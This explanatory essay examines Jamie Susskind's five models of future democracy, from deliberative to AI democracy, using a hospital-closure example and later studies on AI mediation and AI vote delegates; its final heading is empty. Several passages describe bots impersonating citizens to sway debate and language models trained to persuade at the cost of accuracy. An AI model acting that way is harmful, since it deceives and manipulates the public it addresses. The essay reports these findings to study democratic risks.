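# Jamie Susskind's five models of future democracy in Future Politics

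## The book and its question about democracy

*Future Politics* (2018) is a book of political theory by Jamie Susskind, a British barrister. Susskind considers what digital technology may do to power, liberty, democracy and justice, and describes five forms democracy could take in future: deliberative, direct, wiki, data and AI democracy. According to LSE's *Future Politics* (2018), the notice for a public lecture, he studied history and politics at Oxford before turning to law, and was a fellow of Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society.

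The book's central question is how far powerful digital systems should direct and control people's lives, and on what terms. Susskind expects it to replace the great argument of twentieth-century politics, which was about how much of collective life the state should determine and how much to leave to markets and civil society. E-International Relations' review of *Future Politics* quotes the passage in which he draws this contrast (p. 361). By "politics" he means the ways in which human beings order and bind their collective life (p. 74). He said in Carnegie Council's *Future Politics, with Jamie Susskind* (2018) that he chose a broad definition because one limited to parliaments and politicians would miss new forms of power. A social network's rules for ranking posts are therefore political in his sense.

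In *Future Politics*, Susskind predicts that power will concentrate in the hands of the state and large technology companies (p. 89). He recommends "digital republicanism", the view that nobody should live under the arbitrary power of those who control digital technology, and he wants citizens to understand the technology and take part in decisions about it (pp. 206–7). The five models of democracy are mostly neither forecasts nor proposals. In Centre for Public Impact's *A conversation with Jamie Susskind on the tech revolution* (2018), he was reluctant to give a blueprint of the ideal future and said he had tried to sketch the arguments that different sides might use. Varghese (2026), reviewing the book in *Philosophy in Review*, reads him as offering direct or wiki democracy as the answer to data and AI democracy. That is hard to reconcile with the interview, so it is safer to treat it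 as Varghese's interpretation.

### The digital lifeworld

Susskind bases his forecast on three technological developments that together lead to what he calls the digital lifeworld. This is a society filled with capable digital systems that are built into everyday objects and record most of life as data. Varghese points out that the word "lifeworld" comes from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. It refers to the everyday world as people live in it before they reflect on it.

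Digital systems are taking on tasks that people once thought only a conscious, creative human could do. Susskind's examples in a talk at the British Academy (2018) included machines that lip-read, transcribe and mimic human speech, and detect lung cancers better than the best human experts. A year later, according to the conference notes in NEXT's *Jamie Susskind* (2019), he used the example of the board game Go. For years people had assumed that Go was too complex for a machine to beat a human, but within 18 months they had come to believe that no human would ever beat the machines again.

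Technology is also becoming part of our surroundings. Computers once filled whole rooms and later shrank to fit in the hand. Susskind expects them to disappear into buildings, appliances, clothes and even bodies, until the distinction between online and offline means little. Thwaite (2019), in *Literature Review on Elections, Political Campaigning and Democracy*, divides this development into five parts: technology becomes more pervasive, becomes more connected, gains more sensors, takes physical form in robots, and surrounds its users through virtual and augmented reality.

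The last development is that more of life leaves a record. Susskind cites an estimate that by 2020 the world would hold at least 40 zettabytes of data, the equivalent of more than three million books for every living person (p. 61). His figures for the pace of growth vary between sources. In *Digital Technology and Government*, an essay for the Berggruen Institute, he writes that two hours now yield about as much data as the whole of human civilisation had produced by 2003. The British Academy's account of his talk gives two days for a similar comparison. The difference matters little, because the argument depends more on what the data describe: what people say, where they go, what they buy, how they feel and whom they know. In the past, most of this went unrecorded.

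Susskind expects these changes to affect politics because the way people gather, store, analyse and communicate information is closely related to the way they organise their politics (p. 19). Rulers need to know who and what they rule, and subjects need ways to learn what their rulers do and to spread ideas about it. The Berggruen essay supports this with historical examples. The first empires rose soon after the invention of writing, and Susskind cites the historian Harold Innis, who called Egypt, Persia and Rome "essentially products of writing". Printing spread subversive ideas across Europe, and political upheaval followed. In the twentieth century, bureaucracies grew up alongside machines for storing and sorting records. Here Susskind mentions the punch cards and tabulating machines of the 1880 US census, from which IBM later developed. The date is slightly off, because clerks counted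 the 1880 census largely by hand, and the slowness of that count led to the machines that processed the 1890 census.

These examples establish only an association, and Susskind claims just that revolutions in information technology were "usually accompanied" by revolutions in politics. We can't predict the direction of the next change from them. Susskind told the Centre for Public Impact that it is a fallacy to assume that a technology suited to a particular social structure will bring that structure about. People had expected the internet to decentralise power because it was a network, but it developed within an economic system that helped those who already held influential positions in the network to gain more power. Voting apps and online assemblies likewise make some kinds of democracy feasible, but their existence doesn't determine who will benefit from them.

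### Perception-control

Before he reaches democracy, Susskind spends five chapters on power, which he defines as a stable and wide-ranging capacity to get others to do significant things that they would not otherwise do, or to stop them doing things they might have done (p. 92). He thinks digital technology confers this capacity through force, scrutiny and perception-control. A self-driving car that will not exceed the speed limit is an example of force, because the passenger cannot choose to break the rule and risk a fine. Scrutiny works by gathering data about people. They discipline themselves when they know someone is watching, and the more a company or a government knows about them, the more easily it can influence them.

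Perception-control is the power to decide what people see and hear of the world, for example by filtering news or search results. It can work before people openly disagree. According to Thwaite's summary of chapter 8, whoever holds this power may prevent a person from desiring something, or convince them that the desire is wrong, shameful or insane. As an everyday example, Susskind told the Carnegie Council that anyone who has run a meeting knows the best way to stop something from changing is to keep it off the agenda.

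Newspapers and broadcasters had this power in the twentieth century. Susskind expects it to pass to algorithms, and if people come to see much of the world through virtual reality, the filtering will extend to what they perceive. The older media addressed a mass audience, but a search engine or social media feed can present each user with a different "slice of reality", as he put it to the Centre for Public Impact. That slice will shape the user's political priorities, and citizens may be left with few shared facts to debate.

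This affects all five models, because discussions, votes, edits to a draft law and data about preferences all depend on what people believe about the world. Someone who controls the flow of information can therefore influence the outcome without interfering with the voting system, and a new voting method does not prevent this.

### Older forms of democracy and the reasons for valuing it

Part IV covers democracy in two chapters. Chapter 12, "The Dream of Democracy" (from page 211), gives the history of democracy and the arguments for it. Chapter 13, "Democracy in the Future" (pages 227 to about 254), presents the five models. This account of the two chapters is based on Susskind's essays, interviews and talks, which cover much of the same material, and on reviewers' paraphrases of other parts.

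Susskind said at NEXT that direct democracy has been a dream since the fall of Athens. Citizens there, who were free adult men, met in an assembly and voted on laws and policies themselves. In his account, later generations disregarded the idea for centuries because modern states were too large and too complex for it. A voting app largely answers the objection about size, but it does much less about complexity, since citizens still have to understand what they are voting on.

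Representation replaced the assembly, and Susskind's writings touch on two ways of thinking about it. Theorists in the liberal tradition sought proper limits on what the people should decide, and relied on human rights and the rule of law to restrain the majority. The second view is elite or competitive democracy, which the E-International Relations reviewer mentions as a very limited kind of representation. In this model, often associated with the economist Joseph Schumpeter, rival groups of politicians compete for votes and the winners govern, while citizens do little beyond choosing which group wins. In the Berggruen essay, Susskind similarly describes the citizen's part in current elections as ticking a box every few years to choose between a handful of candidates.

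Susskind gives, or reports, several reasons for valuing democracy, and these are the standards by which to judge his five models.

John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, argued that taking part in politics develops people's faculties. According to the E-International Relations review, Susskind notes that citizens would lose this benefit if their data replaced their own participation. The review also cites Aristotle, who thought politics depended on forming character through the cultivation of virtues, though it is unclear whether Susskind or the reviewer introduced him. With or without Aristotle, the argument is that democracy is good partly for its effect on the people who practise it, so a well-chosen policy is not enough.

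Another reason is that democracy represents people. Mind Matters' *Should robots run for office?* (2018) quotes at length an excerpt adapted from the book, in which Susskind asks whether digital systems "might better represent the people" than members of the US Congress do. The question makes sense only if representation means a good match between government and what citizens want or need. If it also means that citizens authorise someone to act for them and can later dismiss that person, a good match is only part of what they are owed.

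Susskind's definition of deliberation contains another standard, which is that the members of a community discuss political issues to find solutions that all, or most, reasonable people can accept. A majority of any size falls short of this standard if it wins a vote without giving the losers reasons.

Susskind also argues for limits to democracy, based on the quality of the decisions it produces. In an essay in the Berggruen Institute's *Weekend Roundup*, adapted in part from the book, he writes that more democracy is not always better. His example is that nobody would want a crowd to choose their cancer treatment when a trained oncologist could do it. This is persuasive for technical questions, where patient and doctor usually want the same result and the doctor knows more about how to get it. It is weaker for the many political questions on which people disagree about the result they want.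 An expert can estimate what a new hospital will cost, but has no special authority on whether a town should prefer the hospital to a school.

These standards can conflict. A system that could read citizens' wishes from their data with perfect accuracy would represent them very well but leave Mill's citizens with almost nothing to do. People who value democracy mainly for its results may regard that as a convenience, while those who value it as a practice would lose much of what they value in it.

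### Deliberating and deciding

Susskind divides the democratic process into two fundamental elements, deliberating and deciding. Deliberating is the discussion he defines above, and deciding is voting. He deals separately with public administration and the enforcement of law, so the models are more about how a people settles what it wants than about how officials carry it out.

The popular-science blog review *Future Politics* (2018) lists the five models. In deliberative democracy, citizens discuss public questions and look for answers that most reasonable people can accept. In direct democracy, they vote on policies, not only for representatives. In wiki democracy, many citizens write and edit laws together online. In data democracy, some decisions are based on data about citizens' lives and preferences instead of their votes. In AI democracy, AI systems take some political decisions or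 vote on citizens' behalf.

Deliberative and direct democracy correspond fairly closely to the two halves of the process, arguing and deciding. The other models fit less well. People who edit a law together argue and decide at the same time, while data democracy could produce a decision without any discussion. AI systems might join the debate, cast the votes, or do both. A country could also combine models. Susskind suggested to the Carnegie Council that people may come to ask which areas of public policy, if any, are suitable for AI to decide. Elections and direct votes could still be used for everything else.

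### The assumption about AI

Susskind thought that AI could change politics without becoming generally intelligent. In the Berggruen essay, he set aside artificial general intelligence, which he defined as systems that have consciousness and creativity, or that can think or act across many domains as humans do. (Many researchers now leave consciousness out of the definition.) He wrote that people might one day elect robots to parliament or submit to a single superintelligence, but that the world was not there yet, "or even close". He preferred to assume that AI would keep developing in narrower domains, with separate systems for separate tasks.

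Narrow systems were enough for Susskind's argument. Software that only ranks news stories can alter a public debate, and software that only predicts preferences could inform a policy. Particular people still control such systems, so ownership and regulation become urgent questions well before any machine has aims of its own. Susskind told the Carnegie Council that his book was about the important period before "AI overlords" might arrive, and not really about the overlords themselves. According to the E-International Relations reviewer, he also thinks politics could come to an end in two ways, either through superintelligent machines or through a gap in wealth and ability so wide that people no longer recognise one another as equals.

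Susskind told the Centre for Public Impact that he was trying to look about ten years ahead, which from 2018 means 2028. AI has since moved from separate systems for separate tasks to general-purpose language models that can converse, write and act across many subjects. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a thesis from October 2026, already addresses who should control the "digital twins" that such models could provide for citizens.

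## Deliberative, direct and wiki democracy

In deliberative, direct and wiki democracy, people still do the discussing, voting or drafting themselves, and technology gives them new ways to do it. Susskind briefly mentioned a vote on a local hospital in his Carnegie Council interview, and an expanded version of that example can illustrate all three models. Suppose a town must decide whether to close its hospital and send patients to a larger one 40 minutes away, which has more specialists and gets better results in complicated surgery. Closing the local hospital would save money, but some emergency patients would reach a doctor later, and residents without cars would struggle to visit their relatives. The number of patients the longer journey would harm is a matter of fact, but data alone can't settle how much the town should pay to avoid that harm, because that is a question of value.

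### Deliberative democracy

Under the deliberative model, residents would talk before anyone decided and look for a plan that most reasonable people could accept. Supporters of closure would need to answer the resident who cannot drive. They might offer a night bus, or an urgent-care clinic on the old site. The model's main strength is that discussion can produce options nobody had at the start, and the losing side at least hears reasons. People who can't get to a public meeting on a weekday evening can also take part online.

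Susskind is concerned about where this discussion now happens. In his essay for the Berggruen Institute, he points out that a growing share of political debate takes place on platforms owned by private companies, which decide who may take part and what they may say. When these companies ban a controversial figure, people approve or object largely along party lines. If most of the town's argument about the hospital takes place in one social media group, the company's ranking rules will affect which arguments residents see, which is a small-scale form of perception-control.

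He also worries about polarisation. In the book excerpt that Mind Matters quotes, he writes that liberals who use Twitter to follow US House races get 90 per cent of the tweets they see from Democrats, and that conservatives get the same share from Republicans. He adds that groups of like-minded people tend to become more extreme over time, a claim disputed by Denyse O'Leary, the journalist who wrote the Mind Matters article. The Twitter figures describe people following party contests, so they may not apply to a local question. Opinion on a hospital could divide by age, neighbourhood or car ownership, which often cut across party lines.

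In the same excerpt, Susskind argues that deliberative democracy needs "a forum for civil discussion, not a marketplace of screaming merchants". If platforms rank content by clicks and advertising revenue, he says, truth will often suffer and the people with the best technology will win arguments that they should lose. O'Leary replies that the marketplace of ideas in democracies has always been like this. She may be right about the past, but Susskind's argument depends only on the plausible claim that ranking by clicks rewards something other than good reasons. The harder problem is that a forum needs rules and someone to enforce them. Susskind told the Carnegie Council that both state and private control of powerful technologies carry risks.

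### Bots in public debate

Bots are programs that run social media accounts and can pass for people. Susskind, in *Chatbots Are a Danger to Democracy*, an essay for the *New York Times* after the 2018 US midterm elections, called them perhaps the most serious of the longer-term threats to democracy. He cited estimates that bots wrote around a fifth of all tweets about the 2016 presidential election and a third of Twitter traffic before the Brexit referendum. They also started an estimated 60 per cent of the online chatter about a "caravan" of Central American migrants in 2018. (The version of his argument in the Berggruen Institute's *Weekend Roundup* gives around two-thirds.)

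These estimates are rough because researchers often identify bots by signs such as posting frequency, and a prolific human campaigner can be mistaken for one. The figures also measure how much bots posted, which is weak evidence of whether they changed anyone's mind. Susskind acknowledged that most political bots of the time were crude and only repeated slogans.

Susskind predicted that bots would improve until they could match or surpass people in debate. They would have faces, voices and personalities designed to persuade, and the most capable would probably belong to the wealthiest actors. Bots might then crowd citizens out of their own public discussion. In the hospital case, a developer who wanted the land could run 500 accounts posing as residents in favour of closure. The real residents would get a false idea of what their neighbours thought and would have more trouble making themselves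 heard. O'Leary expects less harm. If the technology monopolies decay, she argues, bots will pass to people with less money, and there will be more noise, but any given amount of it will have less impact. Language models have indeed made convincing bots cheap, but noise hinders deliberation even when no single owner dominates it.

Susskind suggested two rules that platforms could write into their code. One would limit how many contributions a bot could make in a day, or how many times it could reply to a particular person. Under the other, moderator-bots would challenge suspect claims within seconds, and platforms would remove any bot that failed to provide a recognised source. Both are useful ideas, but a daily limit works only if the platform can tell which accounts are bots, and a bot's owner could get around it by opening more accounts. The second rule would give considerable power to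 whoever draws up the list of recognised sources.

He also discussed the Bot Disclosure and Accountability Bill, which Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced in the US Senate in 2018. According to his Berggruen essay, the bill would have prohibited candidates and parties from using bots that impersonate humans in public communication. It would also have stopped corporations, labour organisations and political action committees, which raise and spend money on elections, from using bots to advocate for candidates. Congress never passed the bill. These election rules would not have applied to the developer in the hospital example, who supports no candidate.

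### Can AI improve a discussion?

Susskind suggested, more hopefully, that public-spirited bots might prompt people towards more constructive, better informed and more balanced discussion. The best-known test of something like this is the "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *Science* in October 2024.

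The researchers put people in the UK into small groups and asked each person to write an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used these predictions to choose one. Members then criticised this statement, and the system revised it. More than 5,700 people took part across the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views moved closer together after the process.

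This supports Susskind's hope, though 56 per cent is a modest lead. Each participant wrote to a machine and read what it wrote back, but they never talked to one another, which leaves out much of what people value in deliberation. The system also didn't check facts, so a group considering the hospital could agree on a statement with incorrect ambulance times.

A speaker in *Democracy and Artificial Intelligence* also objects that statistical models capture the middle of a range of opinion and lose the people at its edges, while a good deliberative forum tries to bring those people in. Tessler and colleagues partly answer this with their finding that successful statements made room for dissenting views. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) is more sceptical about the whole aim, arguing that what the people truly want is elusive and that polls and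 elections only approximate it. A statement from the Habermas Machine is best understood as another approximation. It records what a few people could accept after a short exchange, and a town would still need a reason to treat it as binding.

More recent evidence also supports Susskind's fears. In December 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* on experiments in which almost 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and the choice of instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make them less accurate. The effect may be smaller outside an experiment, because the participants had agreed to the conversations, whereas a bot on social media must first get someone's attention. The developer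 and the town council could start from the same language model and use it for propaganda or mediation, depending on how they trained and instructed it. Susskind had written that what ultimately matters is how people engineer these systems, who controls them and what uses the rules permit.

### Citizens chosen by lot

A discussion among tens of thousands of people is hard to run well, with or without AI. One alternative is to choose a smaller group at random, as courts do with juries. Schneier on Security's *Reimagining Democracy* (2025) describes a version in which a few hundred representative people hear from experts and debate for several weeks before deciding on a budget or an environmental rule. For the hospital, the town might choose 50 residents, pay them for their time and let them question doctors, accountants and bus operators.

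"Deliberative mini publics" are the only part of the three models that Susskind clearly endorsed later. Discussing his second book, *The Digital Republic* (2022), in Bristol Ideas' *Jamie Susskind In conversation with Andrew Kelly* (2022), he supported using them for technology policy, as a supplement to legislatures. He suggested that a citizens' jury might look at a proposed merger between technology companies. Mini publics are a small part of his programme, and the remedies he listed in Democracy Paradox's *Jamie Susskind Explains How to Use Republican Ideals to Govern Technology* were mainly professional duties, product standards, better regulators and broader antitrust law.

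Susskind told Bristol Ideas that mini-publics have a high rate of success with difficult social and political problems, citing Ireland's assembly on abortion. The example is a little awkward for him, because he said in the same interview that he was "not wild about referendums". The Irish assembly made its recommendations in 2017, but changing the constitution required a referendum, which was held in 2018.

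Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, however, argues that President Macron's attempt to use such assemblies against public discontent in France appears to have failed. It also objects that the theory behind them treats citizens as disinterested individuals who exchange arguments, while real politics depends on lasting groups with their own interests. The hospital's staff, its patients' association and the local taxpayers' group would still exist after 50 randomly chosen residents had gone home, and they would have little reason to accept the result if they had no part in the process.

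### Direct democracy

In direct democracy the residents would decide the question themselves. Susskind writes in the Berggruen essay that future citizens might vote on several policies each day, using smartphones or whatever replaces them. He calls this "possible, if not necessarily desirable". The town would send every adult a summary of the arguments for and against closure and give them perhaps a week to vote.

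A direct vote lets people decide each issue separately. In an ordinary election, a voter chooses a whole set of policies at once. Someone who agrees with a candidate about schools may have to accept that candidate's plan to close the hospital. A direct vote also makes it harder for a council to claim public support it doesn't have.

Direct democracy would require a lot of work from citizens. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, considers it infeasible for people acting alone because communication is burdensome and legislation is complex. *Citizen of the Future*, an essay from the archive of the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, makes a similar case against daily electronic votes, since representatives can study the issues all day while citizens have other full-time jobs. Three votes a day, with 20 minutes of reading for each, would take seven hours a week. Most people would skip the reading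 or the vote, and those who remained would be unusually committed or have more free time than most.

Low participation is already a problem with occasional votes. When Bristol held a referendum in 2022 on whether to keep its directly elected mayor, turnout was below 29 per cent, according to Susskind's interviewer at Bristol Ideas. About 59 per cent of voters, or roughly one in six of those entitled to vote, chose to abolish the post. A phone app would make voting easier and might raise turnout, but it would not give people more time to think. Susskind complains that in referendums people talk across each other and then someone adds up the votes. The hospital ballot has the same weakness if the only options are "close" and "keep", because a resident who wants an urgent-care clinic cannot say so.

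### Liquid democracy

Liquid democracy is a response to people's lack of time to vote on every issue. Residents may vote on an issue themselves or give their vote to someone they trust, and in most versions they can take it back at any point. In Susskind's examples, people give their votes on the local hospital to a consortium of doctors and nurses, and their votes on city design to architects and urban planners. A resident could delegate both of these votes and still vote on schools herself.

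Suppose the town has 10,000 voters. Of these, 4,000 vote directly, and they favour closure by 2,400 to 1,600. Another 3,000 have delegated their votes to the doctors and nurses, who vote to keep the hospital open. The remaining 3,000 neither vote nor delegate. The hospital stays open by 4,600 votes to 2,400, although most of those who voted directly wanted to close it.

One could defend this result because the 3,000 chose their delegates freely, and the delegates know more about emergency care than most residents do. But the doctors and nurses may work at the hospital and stand to lose their jobs. Expertise and self-interest often go together, since the people who know most about an institution tend to depend on it. The town could reduce the problem by requiring delegates to declare their interests and publish their votes, and by giving residents a few days to withdraw a delegation before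 the count.

The German Pirate Party used liquid-democracy software for its internal debates, and in 2015 Christoph Kling and colleagues studied the voting records to see how delegates behaved. A few "super-voters" had collected enough delegations to have great theoretical power, but in many cases they voted with the majority and did not fully use their power to change results. This is reassuring only up to a point, because the Pirates were volunteers with similar politics and an internal party vote rarely puts anyone's job at risk.

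### What the cancer analogy shows

Susskind illustrates the limits of majority decision mainly by arguing that nobody would let a crowd choose their cancer treatment. The analogy is weak on questions of value, even within medicine. An oncologist can tell a patient that one treatment offers a better chance of survival and another offers fewer side effects, but the patient decides which matters more. If the analogy applies to politics, it suggests that experts should advise and the people affected should choose, which is much closer to a well-informed direct vote than to government by experts.

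The analogy also combines two objections to the crowd, that its members know too little about cancer and that the treatment is none of their business because it concerns someone else's body. Even a crowd of oncologists would have no right to overrule the patient. But the hospital closure affects everyone in the town, so they all have some claim to a say in it.

How much that claim matters depends on what democracy is for. *Democracy and Artificial Intelligence* argues that if democracy is only about the quality of its answers, there is a strong case for handing decisions to whoever, or whatever, gives the best answers. That case fails if democracy is also about morality and public reason.

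Susskind mentions human rights and the rule of law in the same passage, and these limit majorities better because they don't depend on voters being ignorant. Even a well-informed majority has no right to deny treatment to an unpopular minority. He expects these limits to cause conflict. As technology makes it possible to vote on more questions, some people will claim that more democracy is always better, and he predicts new political divisions over that claim.

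### Wiki democracy

A vote on the hospital requires a proposal, and in wiki democracy the citizens write it together. Susskind's Berggruen essay and his 2018 interview with the Carnegie Council leave this model out, so the descriptions here come from reviewers. The E-International Relations review of *Future Politics* presents it as a way to revive direct democracy by involving citizens in formulating laws. Varghese's review treats direct and wiki democracy as one idea and compares it to Linux and Ubuntu, operating systems that many people have built together with openly available code. Susskind's book names the two models separately, with good reason, because choosing between finished proposals is a different activity from writing one.

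The town might put a draft hospital plan online and let any resident edit it. The site would record every change and who made it, and people would argue about disputed passages on a discussion page, as Wikipedia's editors do. After two months, editing would close and the plan would go to a vote. Residents could add knowledge that officials lack. For example, a night-shift nurse may know that the last bus leaves before her patients' visitors do. The plan could also include options other than closing or keeping the hospital, such as moving surgery to the larger hospital and leaving urgent care in the town.

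The GovLab's *Legislature 2.0* argues for bringing the public into lawmaking, which it calls "CrowdLaw". In support, it cites research concluding that organised business has captured much of the US political process and that the average American's preferences have almost no effect. If lobbyists already help to write laws in private, an open draft with a public record of changes has clear advantages.

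Wiki democracy would still leave the most active people with more influence. Editing takes more time than voting, and the people with the most time include retired residents, committed campaigners and employees paid by their organisations to take part. On Wikipedia, a small minority of editors makes most of the changes. Legal drafting also demands skill, because a badly defined term can change the effect of a whole statute. And a text with many authors may contradict itself. One group might guarantee 24-hour emergency care while another caps the budget too low to provide it, though each change is popular on its own.

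Open-source projects deal with these problems partly by not being very democratic. Anyone may propose a change to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, but a hierarchy of maintainers, headed by its creator, Linus Torvalds, decides which changes to accept. Contributors who dislike the result can copy the code and develop their own version. Residents can't do that with a law, since a hospital, for example, can't be both open and closed. Developers can also test whether software runs, while people may disagree for decades about whether a law works. The comparison is therefore better evidence that strangers can produce something complicated together than that they can settle a political dispute.

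The Oxford Internet Institute's *Can “We the People” really help draft a national constitution?* (2018) describes a clear trend towards public participation in constitution-making and predicts that digital tools will continue it. Iceland made one of the most ambitious attempts after its banks collapsed in 2008. In 2011 a council of 25 citizens drafted a new constitution, posted successive versions online and took comments through its website and Facebook. The political scientist Alexander Hudson later found that nearly a tenth of the public's written proposals led to a change in the text. In an advisory referendum in October 2012, about two-thirds of voters supported using the draft as the basis for a new constitution, on a turnout of roughly half. Parliament did not pass the draft before the 2013 election, and the old constitution stayed in force.

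Iceland's process was only partly wiki democracy, because the public commented on the constitution but a council of 25 people wrote it. Putting the council in charge of the text helped make it coherent, and the process produced a complete constitution that most voters in the referendum supported. It failed afterwards because the people who wrote the draft had no power to enact it. A town council could likewise invite residents to write a hospital plan and then ignore it, unless it had committed in advance to a binding vote on the finished text.

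## Data democracy and AI democracy

Talking, voting and drafting take time, and many residents of the town with the threatened hospital have little of it. Data democracy and AI democracy would require much less of them. Data democracy bases decisions on data about citizens instead of votes, though human politicians may still make those decisions. In AI democracy, an AI system makes the decision or casts a citizen's vote. People easily confuse the two models because both can draw on large amounts of information about citizens.

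*The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman's chapter on automating politics, describes data democracy, citing pages 246–50 of *Future Politics*. Travel patterns, purchases, searches, social media activity and even metabolic rates would give a fuller and more current picture of what citizens want than votes do. A central system would combine them into a profile of public opinion for politicians to consult when making laws, and a person would still be accountable for the result. Thwaite reports a more far-reaching possibility from Susskind's book, that a future government could be "voted for" by the data from people's devices.

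The two models can also overlap. Lechterman argues that if politicians in a data democracy only process citizens' preferences, AI might do that job more reliably, and a supercomputer could propose or even carry out policies. The town would then have both models at once. But AI democracy doesn't have to rely on behavioural data, since a resident could tell her own AI delegate what she thinks about the hospital.

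### The hospital under data democracy

Under data democracy, the council would study records instead of holding a ballot. Ambulance logs would show how many emergencies the hospital handles. Bus cards and phone locations would show how visitors get there, and local posts and searches would suggest how strongly people feel. The records would also cover many people who never vote.

The council should want most of these figures under any model, but it shouldn't treat them as the residents' decision. A healthy man of 30 may never have visited the hospital and still want to pay for it because his neighbours need it, but the records would suggest he has no use for it. Similarly, a smoker may favour a smoking ban because he wishes he had never started, so his purchases are poor evidence of what he thinks the law should be.

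Lechterman adds that online behaviour such as impulse-buying may reveal people's vices better than their values. He also asks whether data democracy should give equal treatment to preferences that come from ignorance or hatred. The second objection is less damaging, because elections also count hateful votes equally, and a town could use legal rights to protect minorities under either system.

A defender of data democracy could answer the smoker example by collecting opinions as well as records of conduct. This helps, but the more the council has to ask people what they think, the closer it comes to running an opinion poll or a vote. Residents who know their records count also have a reason to change them. Campaigners could book unnecessary appointments to make the hospital look busy. Thwaite mentions the danger of manipulation and also points out that nobody would consciously choose the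 government. Someone who takes a bus to the hospital has not agreed to have the journey counted as a political act.

### How much a citizen could delegate

AI democracy could begin in its most modest form, with apps that advise voters. Susskind described to the Carnegie Council an app that would explain current political issues and use its data about a person to suggest which outcome might be in her interest. It could tell a resident with severe asthma how the closure would affect her, and she would still cast the vote. This leaves room for perception-control, because an app that mentions the savings but omits the longer journey could change her mind.

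A citizen could also let the system vote. Susskind takes this idea from *The Master Algorithm* (2015) by the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos. In his essay for the Berggruen Institute, Susskind imagines software casting hundreds or even thousands of votes a day for citizens. He puts both "vote" and "democracies" in quotation marks. No person could supervise voting at that rate, so a citizen could at most give instructions and check a few results. The advantage is that the town's AI delegates could vote separately on surgery, the night bus, parking charges and the opening hours of an urgent-care clinic.

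In the book excerpt quoted by Mind Matters, Susskind also writes that AIs might help to draft and amend laws "in due course". Having AIs help with drafting arguably delegates less than having them vote, since human legislators would still have to pass the text. But a draft sets the options for everyone, while an AI that votes on someone's behalf represents only that person.

The greatest delegation he considers is letting AIs hold public office. "In the long run", he writes, AIs might become legal persons and stand for election to administrative and technical positions. Albania did something similar in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as an unelected minister and said it would handle public procurement.

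Lechterman doubts that a chatbot could do a politician's job, which includes negotiating with colleagues, managing staff and meeting people with competing interests, though he allows that a more advanced agent might. The objection is weaker for a technical post such as running the ambulance rota, and Susskind is much more favourable to AI in administration than in elections. In his Berggruen essay, he predicts that digital systems will eventually replace bureaucracy, and says he would rather receive social security payments on time from a faceless system than late from a friendly but incompetent official.

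### The argument for AI voting

Susskind introduces the case for AI voting with the words "the argument might run", so he is presenting an argument that someone could make. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A political system represents people better the more closely its decisions follow their interests and values.
2. An AI system with accurate data about a citizen's life, and instructions about her values, could follow them more closely than an occasional vote does.
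3. A democracy that uses such systems therefore has a stronger claim to be democratic than one in which people tick a box every few years.

Susskind himself says that this process "could make a convincing claim" to be more democratic, but in the next paragraph he warns that more democracy is not always better. He takes the argument seriously but does not recommend the system.

The first premise assumes that a person's interests and values support the same vote. A resident who is about to move away would gain from the lower taxes that closure might bring, yet she may believe the town should keep its hospital. Susskind's version gives priority to her values by requiring the system to vote consistently with them. But a value seldom determines a vote. If she tells her delegate to be fair, it could vote for closure because everyone would get better surgery, or against it because people without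 cars would find it harder to reach a doctor. Both votes fit her instruction, so the delegate has to interpret it, and its designers will have influenced how it does so.

Representation can also require that citizens authorise whoever acts for them. AI voting meets this requirement better than data democracy does, because citizens can choose an AI delegate, correct it and switch it off, whereas nobody in a pure data democracy has authorised anything.

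### How well models predict political choices

The second premise is partly a factual claim, and researchers have begun to test it. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) used data on 8,719 choices made by 267 volunteers in an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The volunteers chose between random pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro.

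The researchers trained six language models on the demographic details, political leanings and choices of half the participants, then used them to predict the choices of the other half. The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 76.7 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

They also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing citizens always prefer Lula's proposals and right-wing citizens always prefer Bolsonaro's. The models were generally more accurate. This supports the second premise, because an ordinary election makes citizens choose a bundle, and even a fairly weak model could detect some of the preferences that a bundle hides.

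However, all six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than non-graduates. The gaps remained when the researchers retrained the models on equal numbers from each group, so they didn't arise merely because the volunteers included more liberals.

Uneven errors can matter more than the average error, because they can make the majority lose. Suppose that 5,500 of the town's 10,000 voters want to keep the hospital and 4,500 want to close it. If every voter has a delegate and the delegates are right 75 per cent of the time for both groups, the town keeps the hospital by 5,250 votes to 4,750. If the delegates are right 80 per cent of the time for voters who want to close it but only 65 per cent of the time for those who want to keep it, the town closes the hospital by 5,525 votes to 4,475.

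This illustrates the objection in *Democracy and Artificial Intelligence* that statistical models miss people at the margins. An 82-year-old with no car or smartphone may be among those most affected by the closure and leave hardly any data about it. The best reply is that a delegate can learn from the person it represents and rely less on what similar people think. The models in the Brazilian study had only a short profile of each person whose choices they predicted. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes AI proxies for investors, cites later work in which more personal context made predictions more accurate and less biased.

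One such experiment, by Joon Sung Park and colleagues in November 2024, used two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans to build an AI agent for each of them. Participants repeated their own answers to a major social survey about 81 per cent of the time after two weeks, and the agents predicted their answers 85 per cent as accurately. Survey answers are not votes on a law, but the result suggests that detailed interviews can give an AI much of what it needs to predict a person's views. The participants' inconsistency also shows that an AI delegate may have no fixed opinion to copy. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* has since examined personalised predictions for proposals that Brazilian participants had not yet seen, and the risk of attackers interfering with the digital twins.

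### Later proposals for AI delegates

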